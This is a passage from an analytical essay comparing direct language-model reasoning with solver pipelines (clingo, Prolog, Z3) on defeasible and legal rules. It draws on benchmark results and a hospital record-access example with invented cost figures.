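| Leopards, which are cats, sleep in trees | more likely | 99.9 | 95.2 | 0.8 | stays |
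| Koalas, which are not cats, sleep in trees | more likely | 93.6 | 25.8 | 0.0 | stays |
| Cheetahs, which are cats, do not sleep in trees | less likely | 94.2 | 50.9 | 98.6 | stays |
| Cheetahs do not sleep in trees, and the wumox is one | less likely | 100.0 | 68.9 | 99.4 | withdrawn |
| Dogs, which are not cats, do not sleep in trees | no impact | 0.0 | 66.4 | 100.0 | stays |
| Cats sleep in beds | no impact | 2.1 | 50.0 | 94.3 | stays |

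Llama 3 had the best result, with an F1 score of 0.635 when the three answers count equally, even though it almost never correctly classified irrelevant information. Allaway and McKeown tested GPT-4o on a subset with 200 generics, and it almost never correctly classified supporting information.

The fourth row is closest to the problem that default logic addresses, because the new information concerns the wumox's own kind and defeats the conclusion. Llama 3 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect on it, which is good evidence that a model can apply specificity when the text states both the class relations and the exception, but doesn't show that the model would have thought of the exception itself.

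The other rows require conclusions that vary in strength, which plain ASP cannot express. Clingo either derives that wumoxes sleep in trees or does not, and a confirming example does not make the conclusion any stronger. A solver would need probabilities or weights to distinguish the leopards from the beds. The hospital can decide whether Ana may read a record without degrees of strength, but a doctor weighing two diagnoses needs them.

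Some of the official answers are also debatable. On a sample of 390 questions, human annotators agreed with each other 82% of the time and with the official answers 79% of the time. Annotators agreed with each other only 50% of the time on questions like the one about koalas, so GPT-4o's answer that koalas are irrelevant is not clearly a mistake. Their agreement was 40% on questions in which a real kind of animal weakened the conclusion. One example is the statement that moose that have lost their teeth do not have teeth, which people may reasonably consider irrelevant to other moose. On the remaining types of question, the annotators matched the official answers 96% of the time.

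Background knowledge may also explain why GPT-4's accuracy on questions like the one in the third row was 34 points lower with real animals than with invented ones. Someone who already knows that cheetahs stay on the ground learns nothing new from being told so, and has no reason to lower their confidence about the wumox. GPT-4's lower accuracy might therefore reflect a sensible response to familiar exceptions. Allaway and McKeown instead treat such differences as a sign that models rely on world knowledge rather than reasoning.

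### Where step-by-step logic loses to a prompt

Xiu and Liu found one case in which more formal reasoning seemed to do harm. They tested GPT-4o-mini on the non-monotonic part of Multi-LogiEval, using both ordinary prompts and MultiLogicNMRer, which has the model carry out a solver's algorithm in English. Multi-LogiEval, a 2024 benchmark by Patel and colleagues, combines sentences written by a language model with templates for chains of rules. The table shows percent accuracy by number of reasoning steps.

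| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42.5 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 40.0 |
| Few-shot prompt | 46.8 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| MultiLogicNMRer | 36.2 | 75.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 | 95.0 |

MultiLogicNMRer trails both prompts only on the one-step problems, which Xiu and Liu suggest may require more common sense. That would explain why the method does worst on the problems that involve the least logic. It draws a conclusion only when a stated rule produces it, so it can fail at the first step if a problem depends on an unstated connection. With an ordinary prompt, the model can supply that connection without stating it.

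However, the prompts also scored much lower on one-step problems than on two-step problems. If the one-step problems mainly required common sense, one might expect direct answers to score above 46.8%. Ambiguous questions or questionable labels could also have lowered all three scores. One way to check is to add the missing knowledge to the one-step problems and see whether MultiLogicNMRer catches up.

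### Contracts, tax law and clinical trials

Specialist documents seem a natural place to look for the effect of background knowledge. Nananukul and colleagues tested LOGicalThought, which gives a model a formal program and a solver's results before the model chooses the final label. They used contracts (ContractNLI), US tax law (SARA), clinical trial reports (BioMedNLI) and the rules of the game Dungeons & Dragons. The table shows their published accuracies, averaged over six models.

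| Benchmark | No document | With document | Few-shot | Chain of thought | LOGicalThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 41.7 | 58.1 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 62.7 |
| SARA | 60.3 | 62.6 | 63.9 | 66.9 | 72.0 |
| BioMedNLI | 54.6 | 67.6 | 66.0 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| Dungeons & Dragons | 62.5 | 76.9 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

LOGicalThought has the highest average on every benchmark. Nananukul and colleagues report an improvement of about 11.8 points over the average baseline, but that average includes a prompt that omits the document. Compared with the best of the four prompts for each model and benchmark, the average lead is about 2.9 points, and the best prompt scores higher in four of the 24 comparisons. Standard errors are up to about four points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

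All four baselines are prompts to a language model, so the comparison includes no pipeline in which the solver's answer is final.

The questions also test stated exceptions. Nananukul and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite many of the original hypotheses, partly because current models answered the originals too easily. The defeasible hypotheses have the form "rule unless exception". One is that skin infection was the most common adverse event in a trial unless anemia occurred more often. The system can check this exception against the trial report and does not have to generate it. The largest gain over the best baseline was 5.5 points on these questions, compared with 13.2 on conditional ones, and on ContractNLI accuracy dropped by 0.8 points.

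The prompts forbid outside knowledge when the model extracts rules and facts from the document. This is sensible for legal work, where an invented exception could cause harm. But it means that the benchmark scores measure how well models apply specialist texts and don't measure how they would handle exceptions that a specialist knows and the text omits.

### Writing the missing knowledge into the program

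As with Ana's suspension, defenders of the solver can reply that the model should write the missing knowledge into the program. Once the program includes the three pieces of knowledge about penguins, clingo reaches the right conclusion. This has an advantage over direct reasoning, because an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden in the model becomes a line of code that a person can read, dispute or delete.

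The hospital could make such checks easier by keeping the model's additions in a separate file and running clingo with and without them. If Ana may read Tom's record in both runs, the additions do not affect her case. If the results differ, someone who knows the hospital's practice can review the added lines before anyone relies on them.

An assumption can be written out in a program and still be false, as two programs printed by Nananukul and colleagues show. The first concerns a clause of US tax law that covers stepfathers and stepmothers. The model had to define that relationship in terms of family ties, but its rule counts Bob as Alice's stepfather if he is a sibling of her parent, which would make him her uncle. A comment in the program correctly cites the clause, so a lawyer could find the mistake quickly, but ErgoAI cannot detect it.

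The second program is about a character called Nyssa in Dungeons & Dragons. The rulebook says that a player cannot willingly end a move in another creature's space. The hypothesis claims that Nyssa may end her move in an ally's space unless her speed is zero. The model wrote this rule:

```
can_end_move_in_ally_space(?X) :-
    creature(?X), speed_feet(?X, ?Speed), ?Speed > 0.
```

It turned the hypothesis into a premise and contradicted the rulebook. The program queries only Nyssa's speed, so ErgoAI does not report the false permission, but the rule is still in the model's input when it chooses a label.

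A theorem prover offers more checks, but none of them tests whether a stated exception is true. In the system of Farjami and colleagues, a model adds explanatory statements until the prover can derive the hypothesis. Some of these statements supply an exception, such as the feverish patient who refuses treatment. The system checks that the formulas are well formed, that they do not contradict one another, and that the conclusion follows. With the logic that worked best for it, GPT-4o reached a verified explanation for 77.67% of the 103 problems. That figure measures how often the proof succeeded, and a false statement can pass all three checks. For example, "Penguins fly better than other birds" is false but consistent with the two sentences about Tweety.

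The model may also miss an exception. In *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, GPT-3.5 had to generate facts that would strengthen or undermine a causal claim, and it trailed people by 4.5 points on supporting facts and 10.7 points on undermining ones. Current models are probably better at this, but an omission is still harder to find than a false line because a reviewer sees only what the model wrote. If a program has no rule about suspension, the reviewer has to think of suspension independently.

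None of these studies compares a solver pipeline with direct reasoning on everyday defaults whose exceptions the text leaves out. The closest is Ishay and Lee's comparison on BoardgameQA, where direct answers and the clingo pipeline did about equally well on average. However, the knowledge missing from those problems, such as that nurses work in healthcare, connects a fact to a rule rather than providing an exception. The problems also involve arithmetic and stated priorities, so we cannot tell how much the missing knowledge affected the results.

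A proper test could start from real policies, add cases like Ana's suspension, and take the expected answers from the people who apply the policies. The same model would then answer directly, translate the text literally, and translate it with added background knowledge. Half of the cases should contain an unusual but harmless fact, such as that a doctor works in another department. Otherwise a model that refuses access whenever a case contains something unexpected would get a perfect score.

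## When the solver's guarantee is worth the translation risk

Clingo guarantees that every conclusion it returns follows from the program, that it finds all the answer sets if asked and given enough time, and that it gives the same answers whenever it receives the same program. These guarantees hold whether the program contains only the written policy or also the exceptions that staff take for granted, but they don't cover whether the program matches the policy.

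Repeatable answers matter because companies update their language models without notice. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions in March and April 2026. GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about construction insurance rose from 96.6% to 100%, with the same prompt and the same model name. The next silent change could just as well lower it, and a hospital that had approved the model on its March results would not know. (Simpson and colleagues write for Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine, so they have an interest in the comparison.)

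A language model can give repeatable answers without a solver. Grillo (2025), in *LLMASP*, ran a small language model ten times on a desktop computer with its randomness set to zero, and the output was identical each time. Adding a solver does not make a whole pipeline repeatable, because if the model writes a new program for every request, identical requests can produce different programs and different answers.

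### Three ways to divide the work

The hospital could have the model answer directly from the policy and the request. It could have the model translate both into a new program for every request. Or it could translate the policy once, have people check the rules, and use the model only to extract the facts of each case.

When Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) built Prolog programs for legal questions in *DeonticBench*, they chose a fresh translation for each question over a shared library, because a failure then affects only one question and nobody has to maintain a library when the law changes. A mistake in a shared library affects every case that depends on it, but one review also covers all of those cases.

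LLMASP, the system that Grillo ran, follows the third plan. *Integrating Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models for Enhanced Structured Representation* (Alviano, Grillo et al., 2025) describes it. People write the ASP rules and a short instruction for each kind of fact. The model extracts each kind in response to a separate request, and replies NONE if the text contains no facts of that kind. Clingo then combines the extracted facts with the fixed rules.

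Their example is a shop order that reads "I want three apples. Also add milk." The model extracts two requested products and one quantity, and a rule supplies the quantity that the customer left out:

```
quantity(Product,1) :- request(Product),
    #count{Q: quantity(Product,Q), Q!=1} == 0.
```

The rule sets the quantity to one unless the order gives a different number, so clingo adds one carton of milk and keeps the apples at three. The language model does not need to supply the default.

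For Tom's record, the model would only have to indicate whether he has blocked access and whether there is an emergency. This also reduces mismatched names, because the model would use its common sense to decide whether Tom's condition counts as an emergency instead of inventing predicates such as `unconscious` and `bleeding`.

### How accurately models extract facts

Alviano and colleagues tested extraction on problems from past ASP competitions, using the F1 score, which falls when the model misses or invents facts. With a single prompt describing the problem and the required format, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 73.7% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 90.4%. LLMASP raised these scores to 80.9% and 98.1% at best.

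Moving more of the work into rules helped further. In a puzzle about robots on a board, the smaller model often put walls on the wrong side of a square. Alviano and colleagues instead had the model extract the two squares next to each wall and used ASP to compute the side. With one of their prompts, the score on this puzzle rose from 56% to 95%.

Results vary greatly with the subject. Grillo's tests restricted the output to one of two fixed formats. With the more detailed format and a description of the problem in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 45% on a scheduling problem to 100% on four other problems. With the more compact format, it fell as low as 25% on one problem. A fixed format ensures that clingo can read the facts, but the facts may still be false. Alviano and colleagues also generated their texts from templates, so accuracy may be lower on clinical notes.

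Even with a score of 98%, a missing fact can add a conclusion, which is a risk peculiar to defaults. The hospital program grants access if `blocked(tom)` is missing, and can refuse it if `emergency(tom)` is missing. The reply NONE can mean either that the note rules out a block or that it never mentions the subject. The hospital could ask for "yes", "no" or "unclear" instead, and have staff look at the unclear cases.

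### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital department receives 1,000 requests for records. In 900, the patient has not blocked access. In 80 there is a block and no emergency, and in 20 there is a block and an emergency. A wrongful access costs $500, mostly for the investigation, and a wrongful refusal costs $50 in lost time. If a program fails to run, a staff member decides the request, which costs $10. Translating the policy once and checking it costs $20,000. These figures and the error counts below are invented.

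| Arrangement | Wrongful access | Wrongful refusal | No answer | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 12 | 18 | 0 | $6,900 |
| Fresh translation | 8 | 22 | 20 | $5,300 |
| Checked rules, extracted facts | 4 | 6 | 0 | $2,300, plus $20,000 once |

For the first 1,000 requests, checking the rules is a poor investment, at a total of $22,300. It pays once the savings cover the initial cost:

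```
break-even volume = one-time cost / saving per request
```

Checked rules save $3.00 per request compared with fresh translation, so they recover their initial cost after about 6,700 requests. Compared with direct reasoning, they save $4.60 per request and break even after about 4,300. If each policy change requires $6,000 of new checking, the department needs at least 2,000 requests between changes for the savings over fresh translation to cover it.

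Fresh translation makes fewer wrongful accesses here than direct reasoning but more wrongful refusals, so it is cheaper only if a wrongful refusal costs less than $450. In an emergency department, where a wrongful refusal might cost $1,000 on average, direct reasoning would cost $24,000 and fresh translation $26,200. Checked rules would cost $8,000 and, compared with direct reasoning, would pay for themselves after 1,250 requests.

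Changing the prompt can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Simpson and colleagues changed the prompt to stop Claude Opus 4.6 from overlooking exemptions in an invented law on spacecraft crews. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four in 68 cases, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20. At the hospital's prices, the cost of the errors would have risen from $350 to $10,200.

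### When one rule is wrong

The table assumes that the checked rules are correct. Suppose the reviewers missed the mistake from the earlier example, where a block takes effect only if someone has certified that there is no emergency. Nobody certifies this, so all 80 doctors who should be refused get access. The cost per 1,000 requests rises from $2,300 to about $40,300, far more than either alternative costs.

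If the reviewers miss such a mistake one time in 20 and nobody discovers it later, the expected cost rises by $1.90 per request, and the break-even volume against fresh translation goes from 6,700 to about 18,000. If they miss it more than about 8% of the time, checking never breaks even.

In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn US tax forms into programs. In one version, GPT-5.5 got a single important line wrong, line 35a of Form 1040, which computes the refund. The program calculated 91.4% of all cells correctly but only 35.3% of returns entirely correctly, because every return with a refund failed.

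Errors in direct answers may be more scattered, since the model reads the rules anew each time, but they can also be systematic. Claude Opus 4.6 got seven spacecraft cases wrong, and when Simpson and colleagues repeated each one ten times, it was wrong in all 70 attempts. Asking again or taking a majority vote would not have helped. Most of these errors had disappeared by the next month, although the model's name had not changed.

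A wrong rule is at least easy to repair once someone finds it. Correcting one line fixes all 80 cases, and the hospital can run the corrected program on old requests to find which doctors got access by mistake. With direct reasoning, there is no line to correct, and a new prompt may cause errors elsewhere.

### Tax cases with a price on each error

The best field evidence on the effort of translation comes from SARA, a dataset of tax statutes and invented cases. In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) translated both into Prolog by hand, so that a single query answers each case correctly. They note that other translations were possible.

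In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested all three arrangements on the 100 cases whose answer is an amount of tax. In the third, the model received the hand-translated statutes and the five most similar solved cases, and translated only the facts. If a Prolog program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, they counted the result as a refusal to answer.

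They then estimated what each system would cost a company that paid for its mistakes:

- An overstated tax bill costs the full amount of the overstatement.
- An understatement costs 20% of the shortfall if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the true tax, and nothing otherwise.
- A refusal costs $270, the average price of filing a US tax return.

| Model | Arrangement | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Cost per case |
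|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| | fresh translation | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| | checked statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| o3 | direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| | fresh translation | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| | checked statutes | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| | fresh translation | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| | checked statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
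| DeepSeek-R1 | direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
| | fresh translation | 38 | 10 | 52 | $250 |
| | checked statutes | 40 | 16 | 44 | $379 |

Refusing every case would cost a company $270, so any system that costs more is worse than none. Direct reasoning exceeds $270 with all four models, and fresh translation exceeds it with none. With GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, fresh translation gets fewer cases right than direct reasoning, but it costs less because it refuses many cases it might otherwise get wrong.

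The size of the errors matters more than their number. With checked statutes, GPT-4.1 made eight errors and GPT-5 made nine. After subtracting the refusals, GPT-4.1's errors cost about $2,900 each on average and GPT-5's about $25. A few very large errors can dominate such an average, and the uncertainty on GPT-4.1's $248 is $342 in either direction. (In their text, Jurayj and colleagues attribute the lowest cost, $15.78, to a version that answers only when two attempts agree. According to their table, it belongs to GPT-5 with a single attempt, and the two-attempt version costs $29.28.)

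Extracting facts is also a different skill from solving the case. Among the larger models, those without long reasoning were better at extraction. GPT-4.1 got more cases right than o3, and DeepSeek-V3 got 78 right while DeepSeek-R1 got 40. A cheap, fast model may therefore be enough to extract the facts once the rules exist.

The costs leave out the work of translating the statutes and the example cases. With GPT-5, checked statutes save about $107 per case compared with fresh translation. If the translation cost $100,000 (an invented figure), it would pay for itself after about 940 cases. Han and colleagues report that Direct File, the US government's free filing system, cost $16 million. Most tax software needs much more than a set of rules, but at the same saving even $16 million would be recovered after about 150,000 returns. The saving on real returns would probably be smaller, since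 SARA covers nine sections of the tax code, which its creators edited to remove ambiguity.

### Translating the rules once with a model

Models may reduce the initial work of writing the program. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a model wrote one function for each cell of the tax forms, ran the program on test returns, and rewrote the functions whose results were wrong. The researchers then ran the finished program, unchanged, on new returns that accountants had written. With GPT-6 as the model, the program got 100% of them right for both 2024 and 2025. When models worked out the returns directly, the best result for 2025 was 66%, from GPT-6 with web search.

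Most of that improvement came before any repair. GPT-6's first translation got 95% of the 2025 returns and all of the 2024 returns right. The direct and program scores for 2025 may also come from slightly different sets of returns. The direct scores move in steps of 2 points and the program scores in steps of 2.5, which would fit 50 and 40 returns.

Tax forms are unusually easy to translate because their instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers and specify what to calculate in each cell. The experiment also gave the program taxpayer data rather than a written description of the taxpayer, so it tested the quality of the rules more than the extraction of facts. A hospital policy involves fewer calculations but requires more interpretation.

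Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, applied the same approach to regulations but replaced human reviewers with a second model call that scores the translated code. The code produces a checklist, which a model answers for each case. In one case, an agency had passed on personal images in June 2020 but disclosed this only in October 2021. A model that answered directly noted the disclosure and found no violation, while the checklist included a question about the date. On three sets of rules on AI and privacy, the system beat other methods by 3.1 to 12.3 points of F1. On US tax law and telemarketing rules, it gained only 1.4 and 1.3 points of accuracy.

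### Fresh translation on legal texts

Dou and colleagues compared direct answers with fresh Prolog programs on the hardest questions in their benchmark. Averaging their scores over eight models gives these results:

| Questions | Direct | Fresh Prolog | Fresh Prolog with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 25 | 21 | 15 |
| Tax, yes or no | 54 | 31 | 35 |
| Airline baggage fees | 18 | 9 | 55 |
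| State housing law | 24 | 42 | 42 |
| Immigration appeals | 49 | 50 | 45 |

(Tax amounts and baggage fees use accuracy, and the others use macro-F1.)

Neither method wins overall. Solved examples helped a lot with baggage fees, where every case applies the same policy, but did not help with tax amounts. The hard questions may also favor one method because of how Dou and colleagues selected them. Direct answers on housing law score far below the 50 or so expected from guessing yes or no, which suggests that the selection favored questions that models tend to get wrong. Each set has only 28 to 80 questions, so the individual scores are very uncertain.

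As with the SARA cases, Prolog led to more refusals and direct reasoning to more wrong answers. A third study, *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), found a similar difference in the kinds of errors when it tested five models on whether statements follow from real confidentiality agreements. On average, the models wrongly said that a statement followed in 21% of all cases when they answered directly, compared with 7% when a model translated the text for the SMT solver Z3. But the solver version missed more statements that did follow, at 17% of cases compared with 5% for direct answers.

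If "follows" means that a doctor gets access, the solver version would wrongly grant access less often and wrongly refuse it more often. It was more accurate overall only with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.5% compared with 63.1%) and less accurate with the other four models. Z3's monotonic logic probably explains some of the missed statements, since it also made models answer "unknown" too often on default rules. An ASP version might answer "follows" more often.

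Both methods must also handle texts that people interpret differently. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning gave the same label in only 81% of cases, mostly because they differed on which unstated assumptions a reader may make. A hospital would have to settle such questions before anyone could call a translation correct. With checked rules, it has to settle them once, in a form that staff can read.

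### Checking a translation

Test cases with known answers catch mistakes only in the parts of the program they run. Han and colleagues repaired their 2024 program using returns that ran 94.6% of its cells but only 44.0% of the branches, the alternative paths within those cells. Even the final test, on which GPT-6 scored 100%, left more than a quarter of the branches untested. In default rules, the untested branches are likely to be rare exceptions. The hospital policy has only two facts that vary, so four tests cover every combination, but 20 such facts would have about a million combinations.

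The expected answers can be wrong as well. Han and colleagues compared 50 cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a human version. A coding agent proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. The model was wrong in six of the seven. In the seventh, the human version gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

Reading the answer sets can reveal errors that no test was written to catch. A list of everyone the program allows to read a blocked record would expose the rule that demands certification, because every doctor would be on it. But a reader may not notice that a whole answer set is missing, as with Toby.

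Translating the program back into prose lets staff who don't know ASP compare it with the policy. But English can blur the two kinds of negation, since `not blocked(P)` and `-blocked(P)` can both become "the patient has not blocked access". The stiff template English from Ren and colleagues' benchmark keeps them apart. It is also safer if the model that writes the prose has not seen the policy, so it cannot fill in what is missing from the program. Wang and colleagues mention an automatic version of this check, which tests whether a formula keeps its meaning when a model translates it back and forth. This test does not establish which unstated assumptions are justified.

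Comparing two independent translations exposes accidental slips, but not a misreading that both share. Jurayj and colleagues tried this on the SARA cases by sampling two programs from the same model and refusing to answer unless the results matched. With o3, wrong answers fell from 15 to 9 but refusals rose from 10 to 26, so the cost per case rose from $47 to $78. Requiring two direct answers to agree was more useful. With DeepSeek-R1, it cut the cost from $304 to $94, because without this check a direct system never refused to answer. Two different models would probably share fewer misreadings, but Jurayj and colleagues did not test this.

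The hospital could also send a request to staff whenever the solver and a direct answer disagree. On the SARA cases, GPT-4.1 made no errors when its direct answer had to match the result from the checked statutes, but it refused 53 of the 100 cases. At that rate, the hospital would refer 530 of its 1,000 requests. Even at $10 each, this would cost $5,300, more than twice the $2,300 that errors cost with checked rules.

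Disagreements would probably be rarer at the hospital because its questions have only two answers. Agreement would also be weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, while two wrong calculations rarely produce the same tax bill. The check also sends staff the cases where the model applies an exception that the program lacks, such as Ana's suspension.

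### Which arrangement fits which task

Checked rules suit organizations that decide many cases under the same stable policy, because the work of checking the rules is spread across all those cases. The relevant facts must also be ones a model can extract reliably, since clingo treats an exception the model missed as one that doesn't exist. The argument for checked rules is stronger when errors are serious, but only if reviewers can find a wrong rule before it affects every case it covers. Checked rules also help organizations that have to justify decisions to patients or regulators, because they can explain every decision with the same lines of code.

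Fresh translation makes more sense when the rules change from one question to the next, as with housing law in different states, because no single translation would be reused enough to justify the work of producing it. It is most attractive when defaults conflict and the answer requires a search through several extensions, which models often get wrong on their own. The text should use its terms consistently, because loose wording led to many translation errors in Xiu and Liu's tests. Refusals must also do much less harm than wrong answers. On the tax cases, that difference made fresh translation worthwhile even for models that got fewer answers right with it.

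Direct reasoning is the better choice for occasional questions about a short chain of exceptions. Strong models already answer most of these correctly, and translation adds a step that can fail. Direct reasoning also has an advantage when the important exceptions are unwritten, if the reader wants sensible advice rather than a ruling on what the text permits. Its errors should have minor consequences or be easy for a person to catch, because the model rarely refuses or reports an error when it goes wrong.

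A hospital could decide routine requests with checked rules and use a model to search the case notes for anything the rules do not cover. If the model may only refer cases to staff, and never grant or refuse access, each mistake it makes costs $10 and the written policy still governs everything else.
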